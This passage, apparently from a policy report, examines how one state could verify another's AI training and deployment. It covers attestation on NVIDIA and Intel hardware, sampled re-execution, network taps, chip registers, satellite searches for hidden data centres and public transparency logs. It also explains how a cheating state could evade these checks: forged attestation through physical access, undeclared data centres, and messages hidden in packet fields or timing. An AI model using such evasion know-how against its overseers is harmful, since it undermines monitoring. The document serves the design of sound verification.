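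In exchange, the method gives up full soundness. It is designed to catch a prover that runs a different model with clearly different outputs, and it did so in every test on a small image classifier and on Llama-2-7B. Three kinds of forged record also failed across millions of paths. But if a prover changes just one neuron in a layer of N, each path has at most a 1/N chance of catching it. For a layer of 5,000 neurons, State B would need about 15,000 paths for a 95 percent chance of detection. It is still unknown whether the method can protect language models against every kind of cheating. Like Sable, the method would also gradually expose a private model's weights.

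### Who may hold the secrets

Re-running a sample of the work brings back the need for a trusted party. TOPLOC and both DiFR tests require the verifier to have the model's weights, and re-running a training step also requires the training data and code. If State B did the re-running, it would receive what State A wants to hide, and if State A did it, State B would have to trust State A's machines. A neutral inspectorate would need honest staff and a network that foreign intelligence services could not break into.

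For some checks, a table of correct answers could replace the weights. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, the user encrypts the prompt, hides three extra tokens in it and compares the model's scores for these tokens with scores calculated in advance. On the paper's measure, rounding changed the scores by at most 10.9, while one step of fine-tuning changed them by at least 471. But a trusted party has to calculate the table, and a provider that ignored one random token of a 100-token prompt would still pass about 97 percent of the time. The method also assumes that the weights are public, so it would need changes before State A could use it.

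Peigné-Lefebvre and his colleagues propose that State A re-run the chosen steps itself and prove parts of the result in zero knowledge. This protects the secrets but brings back some of the computational overhead of proofs. Alternatively, the two states could put the re-executing machines in a sealed room at D that both have inspected, similar to the trusted clusters that Baker and colleagues propose. State B would have to trust that the machines did the work, and State A would have to trust that only the agreed results could leave the room. If the room released one pass-or-fail result for each of 300 checks, those results could carry at most 300 bits, while a hundred-word description of a training method contains about 5,000.

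## Hardware attestation and the trust it places in chip makers

The two states could rely on attestation instead of putting the re-executing machine in a sealed room. State A puts the weights into an enclave, a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator is not meant to read or alter, and the chip signs a statement identifying the software running there. This takes far less computation than a proof, but State B has to trust the chip's maker and believe that State A, which owns the building, has not tampered with the machine.

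### From the factory to the signed report

Suppose State A will run State B's 1,000 test questions in an enclave at data centre D. Attestation starts in the factory, where the maker gives each chip its own secret key. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how this works in NVIDIA's H100 from patents, published driver code and experiments. NVIDIA burns the key into the chip, where nobody can change it, and signs a certificate to certify that the matching public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA chip.

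When the machine starts, it hashes each important piece of software as it loads. These hashes are called measurements. The H100 combines its factory secret with the measurements of certain firmware (the chip's built-in software) to create a second key, which it uses to sign its reports.

State B now sends a random number, and the chip returns a signed report containing that number and the measurements. The random number stops State A from reusing an old report. State B checks the signature and follows the certificates up to the maker's root certificate, using its own copy of the root so that State A can't substitute a false one. It also checks with the maker's online service whether any of the certificates has been revoked. Finally, it compares the measurements with the expected values. NVIDIA publishes the expected values for its firmware and drivers. For the test program, State B can calculate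 the value from the source code or look it up in a public log.

The two states send their secrets only after these checks. The enclave creates a new pair of keys and includes the public key in its report. State A encrypts the weights with that key and State B encrypts the questions with it, so only the enclave can decrypt what they send.

A valid attestation report means that a genuine chip started the approved software. It does not mean that the software's verdict is fair or correct, as Bicakci (2026) points out in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*. A program that miscounts dangerous answers will pass attestation every time. The start-up measurements also leave out anything the program loads later, so the program has to hash the model weights it receives and have the chip sign the hash.

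### A benchmark on a hidden model

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype of such a test. The developer and the auditor each send encrypted files to an enclave, which runs the auditor's program on the developer's model and releases one overall result. A sandbox keeps the program from interfering with the rest of the enclave. The chip then signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions to the result. Once the model is deployed, a user can send prompts to an enclave that accepts only a model with the audited hash, and each reply comes with a signed statement. State B could use that statement to check that the reply came from the model that passed.

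The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, and memory was short. Schnabl and colleagues therefore used a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and compressed its weights to 4 bits. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summaries and toxic conversations:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | General knowledge score |
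|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave was only 10 percent slower than the same number of cores without one, but it cost more than twice as much because it needed a larger machine. It cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of that gap came from not using a GPU, since a processor without an enclave already cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU, which is the paper's headline figure.

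Compression also changed the model. An enclave can do the compression itself and sign a statement that the compressed model came from the full one. Schnabl and colleagues treat an audit of the compressed model as a valid approximation. But the statement shows only where the compressed model came from, so either State A would have to deploy that model or State B would have to accept that the full one might behave differently.

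### Adding GPUs

Current systems connect an enclave on an Intel or AMD processor to NVIDIA GPUs. Software in the enclave checks each GPU's attestation report and agrees on encryption keys with the GPU, and data then travels between them encrypted. The data is unencrypted inside the GPU, but a firewall blocks access from the rest of the machine. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the H100's control registers, the small memory cells that hold its settings. With protection on, 99.78 percent of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values, and NVIDIA has not fully documented what those registers do. They also found that the contents of commands were encrypted but some information about the commands was not, which could reveal something about the GPU's activity.

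*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the performance overhead of confidential computing on a machine with eight B200s. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures. NVIDIA has the same interest and has reported similar figures. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), from Mozilla, found higher overhead on the H100, an older chip.

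| Measured by | GPUs | Work | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Replies from a 229-billion-parameter model, tuned software | About 3% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Replies from an 8-billion-parameter model, standard software | 34–39% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Training models with 41 to 43 billion parameters | 11–13% more time, or 24% with 8-bit numbers |
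| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Replies from models with 7 and 30 billion parameters | 15% and 17% lower throughput |

Wang and colleagues give their results as 17.7 and 21.1 percent because they divide the loss by the slower speed. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that on the H200 the penalty shrinks as batches and prompts get larger.

The delay comes almost entirely from moving encrypted data and commands, since the calculations take almost no extra time. On the B200, each command from the processor to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer, and one popular software package sent about 185 commands for every step of a reply. This added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Recording the commands once and sending them as a single batch removes most of the delay. Standard software also leaves the GPU idle while each new token goes back to the processor, and a patch that moves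 this copying into the background brought the slowdown on one GPU below 1 percent. With tuned software, attestation makes a reply take a few percent longer, whereas a zero-knowledge proof takes 50 to 90 times as much computing as the reply itself.

Training slows down more because the GPUs exchange results constantly, and better software can't remove the encryption on those links. With a 13 percent slowdown, a 58-day run at D would take about 66 days. But the 13 percent figure comes from a single machine, and D would need 6,250 machines of that size. GPUs in different machines normally send data directly to each other over the network. Protected mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the processors at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much time that adds. A new standard for connecting devices to enclaves should remove this extra step, but it needs hardware and drivers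 that were not yet available for their machine.

State B would also need a separate report from each machine's processor and each GPU, more than 56,000 in total for D. The machines would have to check one another's reports before exchanging data, or an unapproved machine could join the training run.

### Confidential services for ordinary users

AI companies are interested in enclaves mainly to protect their weights and their customers' data. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design in which a small program, the loader, is the only part of the model server that can decrypt prompts and weights. A separate key server checks the loader's attestation and releases the decryption keys only if the attestation passes. The loader runs only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which requires several engineers to review the code. Engineers can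 then change the rest of the server often without putting the prompts or weights at risk.

Anthropic presented this as early research. According to Bicakci, Microsoft already offers an Azure service that runs a language model inside an Intel enclave, and it publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions.

In Anthropic's design, whoever runs the key server decides which software to trust. If State A ran it, State B would gain very little. Anthropic was also looking at letting other parties check the code and run their own key servers. Two states could each hold half of a key, so an enclave could open the files only after satisfying both states.

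### What State B has to trust

| State B relies on | What could go wrong | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's design | A flaw or hidden function lets someone alter the enclave's work | Outside reviews, or repeating the test on another maker's chip |
| The maker's handling of keys | Someone copies a chip's key or certifies a chip that does not exist | A register of the chips that State B has inspected |
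| The certificate service | It never learns that a key has been stolen, or State B uses an old list | Fetching a fresh list for every check |
| The measured code | The approved program contains a mistake | Both states review the source code and build the program themselves |
| Whoever has custody of the machine | The owner opens it and interferes with the hardware | Guards, seals and inspections |

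The remedies are incomplete. Google reviewed the design of TDX, Intel's enclave technology, but could not examine one component's source code because it was unavailable. The review also excluded attacks that learn secrets from the pattern of a program's memory use. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* explains that when a component needs a security fix, Intel issues new signed versions and everyone involved has to install them. After each update, State B has to assess new code and expect new measurements, and State A could delay installing a fix for a vulnerability it found useful.

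Repeating the test on chips from different makers would help State B, because it could choose which result to believe. Schnabl and colleagues warn that repeating the test this way would also put State A's weights at greater risk, since one broken enclave would be enough to leak them.

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, which complicates attestation between states. If State A were the United States, State B might fear that the US government had ordered a maker to certify false keys. If State A were China, it would be putting its most valuable weights into enclaves designed in a rival country.

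### When the prover owns the building

Chip makers designed enclaves mainly for cloud computing, where a customer rents machines from a company such as Google. Anyone with only a few minutes in the server room would have trouble taking a machine apart unnoticed, and a cloud company caught spying on its customers would lose business. State A, by contrast, employs the guards, controls the cameras, can take as long as it likes and can buy identical machines to practise on. It also has a much stronger motive, since a forged report could hide a forbidden model from a rival.

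In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used physical access to defeat attestation on current Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reported that they also defeated it on the NVIDIA GPUs that depend on those processors.

Intel responded in *TEE.fail* (2025) by restating its position that its products are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. AMD took the same view and had no plans for a fix, according to The Hacker News (2025). Intel did update its lists of revoked certificates to limit the effect of the researchers' forgeries, but noted that a verifier using an old copy of the list would still accept them. Revocation was possible because the researchers had told Intel what they had done, whereas State A would keep its attack secret.

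Later changes have focused on establishing who controls a machine. An ordinary attestation does not show where the machine is, so a genuine chip in an attacker's workshop can produce the same report as one in a guarded data centre. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding a second signature from the infrastructure's owner. Intel now advises verifiers to find out how well a platform is physically protected. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a July 2026 draft by three Intel engineers, sets out a format for signed statements that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. According to Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation, Google has opened a public registry where anyone can check whether an attested machine is one of Google's own.

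These changes help a customer who trusts Google but fears an impostor. They do little for State B, because a signed statement that D's machines belong to State A confirms what State B is worried about. A statement from a body that both states trusted to guard the machines would be more useful, but it would again require a neutral party.

Another proposal, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), does not use the makers' keys. It identifies a GPU by small differences in its timing and adds evidence of its location on the network. This might reduce State B's dependence on NVIDIA, but State A would still control the building, wiring and network where the measurements took place.

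### Sealed housings and simpler chips

State B can limit the damage from a stolen key by registering every chip before the agreement starts and accepting reports only from registered chips. Without the register, State A could use one stolen key to fake reports from any number of nonexistent machines. With it, each stolen key covers only one real machine. A forbidden run of 10^26 operations would use 64 percent of D's quarterly capacity, so State A would have to fake the reports of about 4,000 of its 6,250 machines.

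Tamper-evident housings would make this harder. State B's inspectors could seal each machine in a case that shows if anyone has opened it, then return to check a random sample. If State A had opened 4,000 machines, a few checks would almost certainly reveal it. But State A might need to open only one to fake a benchmark result, and checking 300 seals would find that machine less than 5 percent of the time. It would be safer to run benchmarks on a few designated machines and examine all of them after every test.

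A housing can also contain sensors that trigger the erasure of the chip's keys when someone breaks in, as in the devices that protect banks' keys. The machine could then no longer sign reports, so State B would learn of the break-in without waiting for the next inspection. The drawbacks are that power, cooling and network cables all have to pass through the case, and that a false alarm could stop a training run. Some of D's 50,000 chips will also fail each week, so State A's engineers would need to open machines regularly while State B's inspectors watch.

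The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks existing confidential computing can support checks on less sensitive work at a limited scale. For the most sensitive work, it expects states to need much better data centre security and new equipment built for verification. It doubts that industry alone will reach the level of protection states demand in arms control. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks even from the promises they make to paying customers, so governments would probably have to fund the equipment.

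Such equipment would not have to replace the GPUs. A network tap that signs a record of their traffic can use a much simpler chip than one that runs a model. The two states could vet these taps by taking apart randomly chosen copies, as with the radiation detectors. Their experts might be able to examine every part of a small, old-fashioned chip, but they could hardly do the same with an H100, which has about 80 billion transistors.

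## Tying a cryptographic commitment to real machines and undeclared work

Even flawless proofs from State A cover only the data it chose to commit to. State A could still use data centre D to serve a model other than the one it committed to, keep records that omit half of what D's chips did, or have a second data centre, E, that appears in no records.

State B therefore needs evidence that the records describe the machines in D, that State A's inventory lists those machines correctly, and that no other machines exist. Baker and colleagues point out that such a system is about as strong as its weakest part. For example, if State B had a 95 percent chance of catching undeclared work in D but only a 20 percent chance of finding E, State A would build E rather than hide the work in D.

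### From the records to the machines

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting network taps on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would hash the traffic and send State B only the hashes, while State A kept the traffic. State B could later pick some hashes at random, and State A would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility for re-execution. If State A had secretly deployed another model, the committed weights would not reproduce the replies that users received.

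Neither state has to trust a processor made by the other. An optical splitter, a passive component that divides a beam of light, gives State A a copy of everything that goes to State B. State A can then recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. State B uses splitters in the same way to check the parts that State A controls.

State A might also hide messages in the unused fields of network packets or in the timing between packets. The device overwrites those fields and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Some fields have to be random for security. For these, each state commits to a random number, then both reveal their numbers and the device combines them, so neither state can control the result.

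The design still depends on guards and inspections to rule out a hidden cable or radio link. It doesn't stop secret computation inside D, though it makes the results hard to get out. Information could still leak slowly through the model's replies, because re-execution usually tolerates small differences. Nobody has yet tested the full device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

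Taps between the chips inside D would reveal more about what the chips are doing. But according to Baker and colleagues, tapping all of that traffic would require redesigning advanced networking hardware, some of which comes in the same package as the chip. Taps placed further away are easier to install but reveal less.

State B can also use sensors to measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals, and compare the readings with what the declared work should have produced. If State A declares a job that took ten days, but tests on similar chips suggest it should have taken six, State B can ask what the chips did for the other four. State B has to trust the sensors and its model of how the chips behave, and researchers have not yet worked out how to estimate a chip's operations reliably from such readings.

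Even good sensors would leave a margin of error. If State B could account for D's computing to within 5 percent, about 8 × 10^24 operations a quarter could go undetected. That would be harmless under a training limit of 10^26 operations, but some proposed limits are lower. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposed agreements with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Under the strictest, State A could hide seven forbidden training runs within the margin each quarter.

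A device beside each chip could also save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. State B would have to trust the device's processor and its tamper-proof case.

The same work describes a way to restrict the machines instead of recording everything they do. Engineers would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links within each group and very slow links to the outside. A group could still answer text requests, because replies contain little data, but it could not efficiently exchange the updates that a large training run needs with other groups. State B would have to inspect and monitor the cabling, but it wouldn't need to see State A's code. This would suit a data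 centre that only serves models better than it would suit D, where State A is allowed to train.

### From the machines to the inventory

A tap records only the machines behind it, so State B also needs a list of the chips State A owns. The simplest such list is a register of each chip's owner and location. Inspectors visit the declared sites and check that a random sample of the listed chips is there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates a register as highly feasible within a year, because it needs political will more than new technology.

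An inspection shows only which chips were at a site that day. State A could move chips from D to E a week later, or drive the same chips from one site to the next ahead of the inspectors so that they are counted twice. Serial numbers make double counting harder, and cameras and guards can cover the time between visits. State B then has to trust the cameras, the guards and the labels on the chips, which is why Baker and colleagues suggest identifiers that are hard to forge.

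Chips could also help verify their own location. A server sends a chip a message and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can only make the chip look farther away. However, anyone who extracts the chip's signing key can install it in another machine near the server and move the real chip elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that it will take at least two years to make chips secure enough for these location checks. Adding a separate secure processor and a tamper-proof case to existing chips might take one to two years of development and another year of production.

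New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Inspectors at the chip plants could record each chip as it leaves. State B would have to trust the factory records, and a state with its own chip plants would have to admit inspectors.

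The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Identifying a chip's owner does not establish where the chip is, and Epoch AI has identified the sites of only 15 percent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough for roughly 20 data centres the size of D.

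### From the inventory to undeclared data centres

State B can look for data centre E from space without State A's permission. Satellites detect data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chillers, yet it can fit into a building of 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building is unusual. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit into a shipping container.

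Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. This was one small test, and intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody was trying to hide the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think that State B could rule out a hidden data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

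State A could make detection harder by splitting E into ten sites of 5,000 chips. Each would use about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that a state could probably hide sites of this size and connect them for one large training run. Even if splitting the run made it 30 percent more expensive, a state determined to cheat could afford it. The paper therefore recommends tracking chips over searching for buildings.

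Electricity records could reveal loads that stay high day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, and State A's electricity company answers to its government. State A could also supply its own power. American naval reactors, for example, each produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts.

A secret project's staff may be harder to hide than its buildings. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that companies listed for some earlier models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. If 200 people knew about E and each had an independent 1 percent chance of revealing it each year, State B would have an 87 percent chance of hearing about it within a year. With 20 people, the chance falls to 18 percent, and State A would choose those 20 carefully and watch them closely. As AI takes over more engineering work, a secret project will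 need fewer people.

### RAND's six layers

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation RAND, group the main methods into six layers, three that use equipment and three that use people.

| Layer | What goes in | What State B gets | What State B must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip's own record of its code and data | Signed statements about each job | The chip's designers and makers | Exists, but states could probably defeat it |
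| Network taps | Data passing between machines | Mismatches with the declared work | The taps, their guards and the machines that analyse the data | Needs new hardware and methods |
| Analog sensors | Power, temperature and similar readings, plus re-executed work | An estimate of undeclared computing | The sensors and the model of normal chip behaviour | Has unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Specific allegations | That some staff know of a violation and dare to report it | Could start soon |
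| Interviews | Answers from staff | Admissions and inconsistencies | That staff cannot all lie convincingly | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacked files | Leads, and sometimes direct evidence | Its own agencies | Already in use |

In principle, chip security, inspections and whistleblowers could each address the whole problem, including hidden data centres. Chips with built-in security could refuse to run without a regularly renewed licence, which would make them useless in a hidden data centre. Inspectors could track chips from the factory until their destruction. A whistleblower might know about a false record, a swapped model or a secret building.

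Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement because a state could avoid them, for instance by building a data centre underwater. But few companies have experience building underwater data centres, so avoiding satellites this way could increase the risk that one of their employees reports the project.

A whistleblower programme might let employees confidentially read some of their employer's declarations, meet inspectors regularly in person and receive rewards for exposing false statements. State A would have to allow these meetings and not punish employees who spoke to inspectors.

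### The zero-knowledge warhead test

Nuclear scientists faced the same problem of connecting a proof to a physical object. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston asked how a state could show that an object awaiting dismantlement was a real warhead without revealing its design. Their method compares the object with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, without recording an image that would reveal the design. An information barrier would instead measure the secret information and then hide the reading.

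The test sends neutrons through the object to detectors on the other side. Some parts stop more neutrons than others, so an ordinary exposure would produce an image of the design. To prevent this, the warhead's owner preloads the detectors with the negative of the template's image. Suppose that 300 neutrons would pass through the template at one point and 800 at another, and that the agreed total is 1,000. The owner preloads 700 counts at the first point and 200 at the second. If the object matches the template, every detector finishes at about 1,000. If a fake lets 450 neutrons through at the first point, the detector there finishes at about 1,150.

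Neutron counts vary randomly by about the square root of the total, so a count of 1,000 varies by about 32. The preloaded counts vary in the same way, so the combined counts have the same spread at every point. As a result, neither the totals nor their variation reveals the design of a matching object.

The owner could try to cheat by preloading the film with the negative of the fake. *ZKPs* (2020), a survey of zero-knowledge methods, describes the test with two sealed boxes of film that the owner has exposed in advance. If the inspector decides at random which box goes behind the template and which behind the object, an owner who has prepared a different box for each has a 50 percent chance of a mismatch. After ten rounds with fresh boxes, a fake would have about one chance in a thousand of passing. Any mismatch leaves an image of the difference, so the secrecy protects only honest owners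 who set up the test correctly.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports a laboratory test of the idea. The experimenters compared arrangements of metal cubes using detectors in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. These detectors have no electronics that could conceal a recording device. The experiment supported the physics of the comparison but did not use real warheads.

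If the template is fake, a matching fake will pass every round. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), which tests a different method of comparison, points out that every template measurement depends on the template being genuine. Confirming this would require classified knowledge of how the state has stored and moved its warheads, and the paper does not solve this problem. Inspectors could take a template from a missile on active duty, because a state is unlikely to arm its own missiles with fakes, but someone would have to guard the warhead all the way from the missile to the test.

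*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to track warheads without disclosing sensitive operational data. Inspectors would still need to confirm that the recorded entries matched real weapons.

State A's committed model raises the same problem as the template, because someone has to establish that it is the model in use. The nearest equivalent to taking a warhead from an active missile is to pick replies that the taps recorded from the live service and check whether the committed model reproduces them. State B then has to trust whoever installed and guarded the taps, because mathematics can protect a record once it exists, but only people and institutions can vouch for how it was made.

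### Making cheating too risky

These trust assumptions may be acceptable if State A has to defeat many independent checks at once. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, argues that State B does not need perfect security, because a state that cheats but wants to stay in the agreement must avoid being caught even once. Even a modest chance of detection is enough to deter cheating if the cheater would lose much more by being exposed than it could gain, as with a paid auditor tempted to write a false report.

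State A could rehearse an attack on a copy of State B's equipment, but the attack would have to defeat every check each time State A used it. Three independent checks that each had a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation would together have an 87.5 percent chance. State B could therefore tolerate a weak seal or an unreliable informant if the other checks did not share that weakness.

This is a strong argument when State A has more to lose than to gain. It fails if a hidden model would give State A a lasting military advantage and the only penalty would be a sanction State A could bear. Deterrence also weakens if State A can blame every mismatch on a faulty chip or a software error. But if State B treats every error as a violation, false alarms could soon end the agreement. The working draft therefore recommends testing the system for common errors beforehand and agreeing on steps for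 investigating anything suspicious.

The checks also have to be independent. Taps, cameras and seals at D may use different technology but rely on the same guards. If State A recruited those guards, it could defeat all three at once, and State B's chance of detection might be no better than with one check.

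## Public append-only logs for model provenance

State A's commitments to its weights, test results and training records are useful only if it cannot later dispute what it committed to or when. If it sends them only to State B and the two states later disagree, a third country has to decide which one to believe. State A could also give State B one commitment and the third country another. A transparency log is meant to prevent both problems. It is a public list that an operator can add entries to, but nobody can change or remove an entry unnoticed. Such a log could record a model's provenance, meaning the data and earlier weights it came from, the tests run on it and the date State A deployed it.

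### Hashing entries into one root

Suppose State A's log has eight entries. Software hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. Repeating this step leaves two hashes, then one, called the root. This structure is a Merkle tree. Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the root, so the operator can vouch for the whole log by signing the root.

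To prove that the log contains entry 3, State A supplies an inclusion proof, which consists of the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. State B hashes entry 3 itself, combines the result with these three hashes in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the signed root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log with 2^20 entries (about a million) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

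In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling put one byte in front of each log entry before hashing it and a different byte in front of each pair of hashes. Otherwise a dishonest operator could pass off two joined hashes as an entry.

State B also needs to know that a new version of the log extends the old one. Suppose the log had six entries and now has seven. Let K be the combined hash of entries 1 to 4, I the combined hash of entries 5 and 6, and J the hash of entry 7. With H as the hash function,

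old root = H(K, I)

new root = H(K, H(I, J)).

The operator sends K, I and J, and State B recalculates both roots. Both roots include K and I, so the first six entries have not changed. A consistency proof like this needs at most 21 hashes for a log of 2^20 entries.

Most of the computation needed to log a model goes into hashing its weights. At a billion bytes a second, one processor core would take about 33 minutes to hash the two terabytes of a trillion-parameter model, and 32 cores working on separate pieces would take about a minute. A log therefore takes almost no computation compared with a zero-knowledge proof of the model's replies.

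### Witnesses and split views

A dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log, showing State B one that includes a failed test and everyone else one that omits it. The proofs for each version would be valid. Laurie and his co-authors accept that their checks alone can't detect this, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

An operator who showed different users different versions of the log would have to keep up the deception forever, because no consistency proof can join the two versions again. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026) describes such a fork as permanent and easy to detect. Detection depends on someone comparing the two signed roots, which would prove the fraud because the operator signed both.

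A witness is an outside organisation that remembers the last root it signed for a log and requires a consistency proof before signing a new one. This takes so little storage and computing that volunteers can do it for free for many logs. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda shows how to add witnesses to a small public directory of encryption keys. The user's software accepts an entry only if at least two of three named witnesses have signed the root.

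The number of signatures required determines how many witnesses would have to cheat. Suppose there are n witnesses and users require k signatures. Two conflicting roots need 2k signatures in total. An honest witness signs only one of the roots, while a dishonest witness can sign both, so the operator needs at least

2k − n

dishonest witnesses. With two of three, one is enough. Valsorda's organisation, Geomys, runs both the directory and one of its three witnesses, so by this count it could show two versions of the log while the other two witnesses behaved honestly. That matters little for a demonstration, but it would matter a great deal in a treaty. If State B required eight of ten signatures, the operator would need six dishonest witnesses, though the log would stop whenever three witnesses were offline. With only three of ten, the operator would need no dishonest witnesses at all. Valsorda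 says that in that case the people who read the log should see signatures from at least eight.

The witnesses must also be independent. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 small witness devices held by trusted people around the world. One Google team, TrustFabric, backs all of them, so they provide less protection than witnesses from 15 separate organisations would. In April 2026, Transparency.dev still listed TrustFabric's own production witness as in preparation.

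State B could run its own witness and insist that nobody accept a root without that witness's signature. State B would then know that everyone had the same log without having to trust any other witness. A third country would still have to trust that State A and State B were not colluding, or add its own witness. State B could also stop the log by refusing to sign, so the agreement would need a rule for refusals.

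Monitors, not witnesses, download the log and read its entries for anything suspicious. State B therefore relies on enough honest, independent witnesses and on at least one competent monitor.

### Certificate Transparency after DigiNotar

The best-known logs record the certificates that identify websites. In July 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued certificates for sites that belonged to other people. DigiNotar knew of the break-in by 19 July, but the public learned of it only in late August, after someone used a false Google certificate to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2014) counts at least 531 false certificates, but nobody knows the full number because DigiNotar did not keep records of them all. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September. The loss of its certificates stopped the Dutch from clearing customs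 electronically and buying electricity on the international market.

Laurie and his Google colleague Adam Langley published their remedy that November in *Certificate Transparency* (2011), a post on Langley's blog, ImperialViolet. Authorities would enter every certificate in a public log, browsers would reject any that were not logged, and website owners would watch the logs for certificates they had not requested.

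Certificate authorities objected to waiting for an inclusion proof before issuing a certificate, because an outage might delay issuance for hours or days. Laurie's team settled for a signed timestamp, in which the log's operator promises to add the certificate within a set period. The browser relies on that promise, and someone else has to check later that the operator kept it.

Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* requires such timestamps for all publicly trusted certificates. Log operators must keep their logs available 99 percent of the time, keep the contents consistent and add certificates on time, according to Acer's *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (2025). Mozilla, which makes Firefox, recognises the logs on Chrome's list, according to Wilson's *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*, so Google has a large say in which logs both browsers accept.

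The logs have exposed serious errors. In 2015 Google found an entry for a google.com certificate that Thawte, an authority owned by Symantec, had issued without permission. Symantec later found more than 2,600 improper test certificates, and Chrome stopped trusting certificates from Symantec's old system in 2018.

A more recent case shows that unauthorized certificates can go unnoticed in public logs when nobody is watching. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service for looking up website addresses run by the internet company Cloudflare. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare, which runs logs itself and offers monitoring to its customers, learned of them only in September 2025. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare admits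 that it failed three times. Its monitoring did not cover certificates for numerical addresses, it could not filter the huge number of alerts, and it had therefore not turned on alerts for all its domains. It also mishandled the first two reports from outsiders.

Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. It also called the discovery lucky, because most software that uses such lookup services does not require certificates to be logged. A log works best when the people who rely on its entries reject anything that is not in it.

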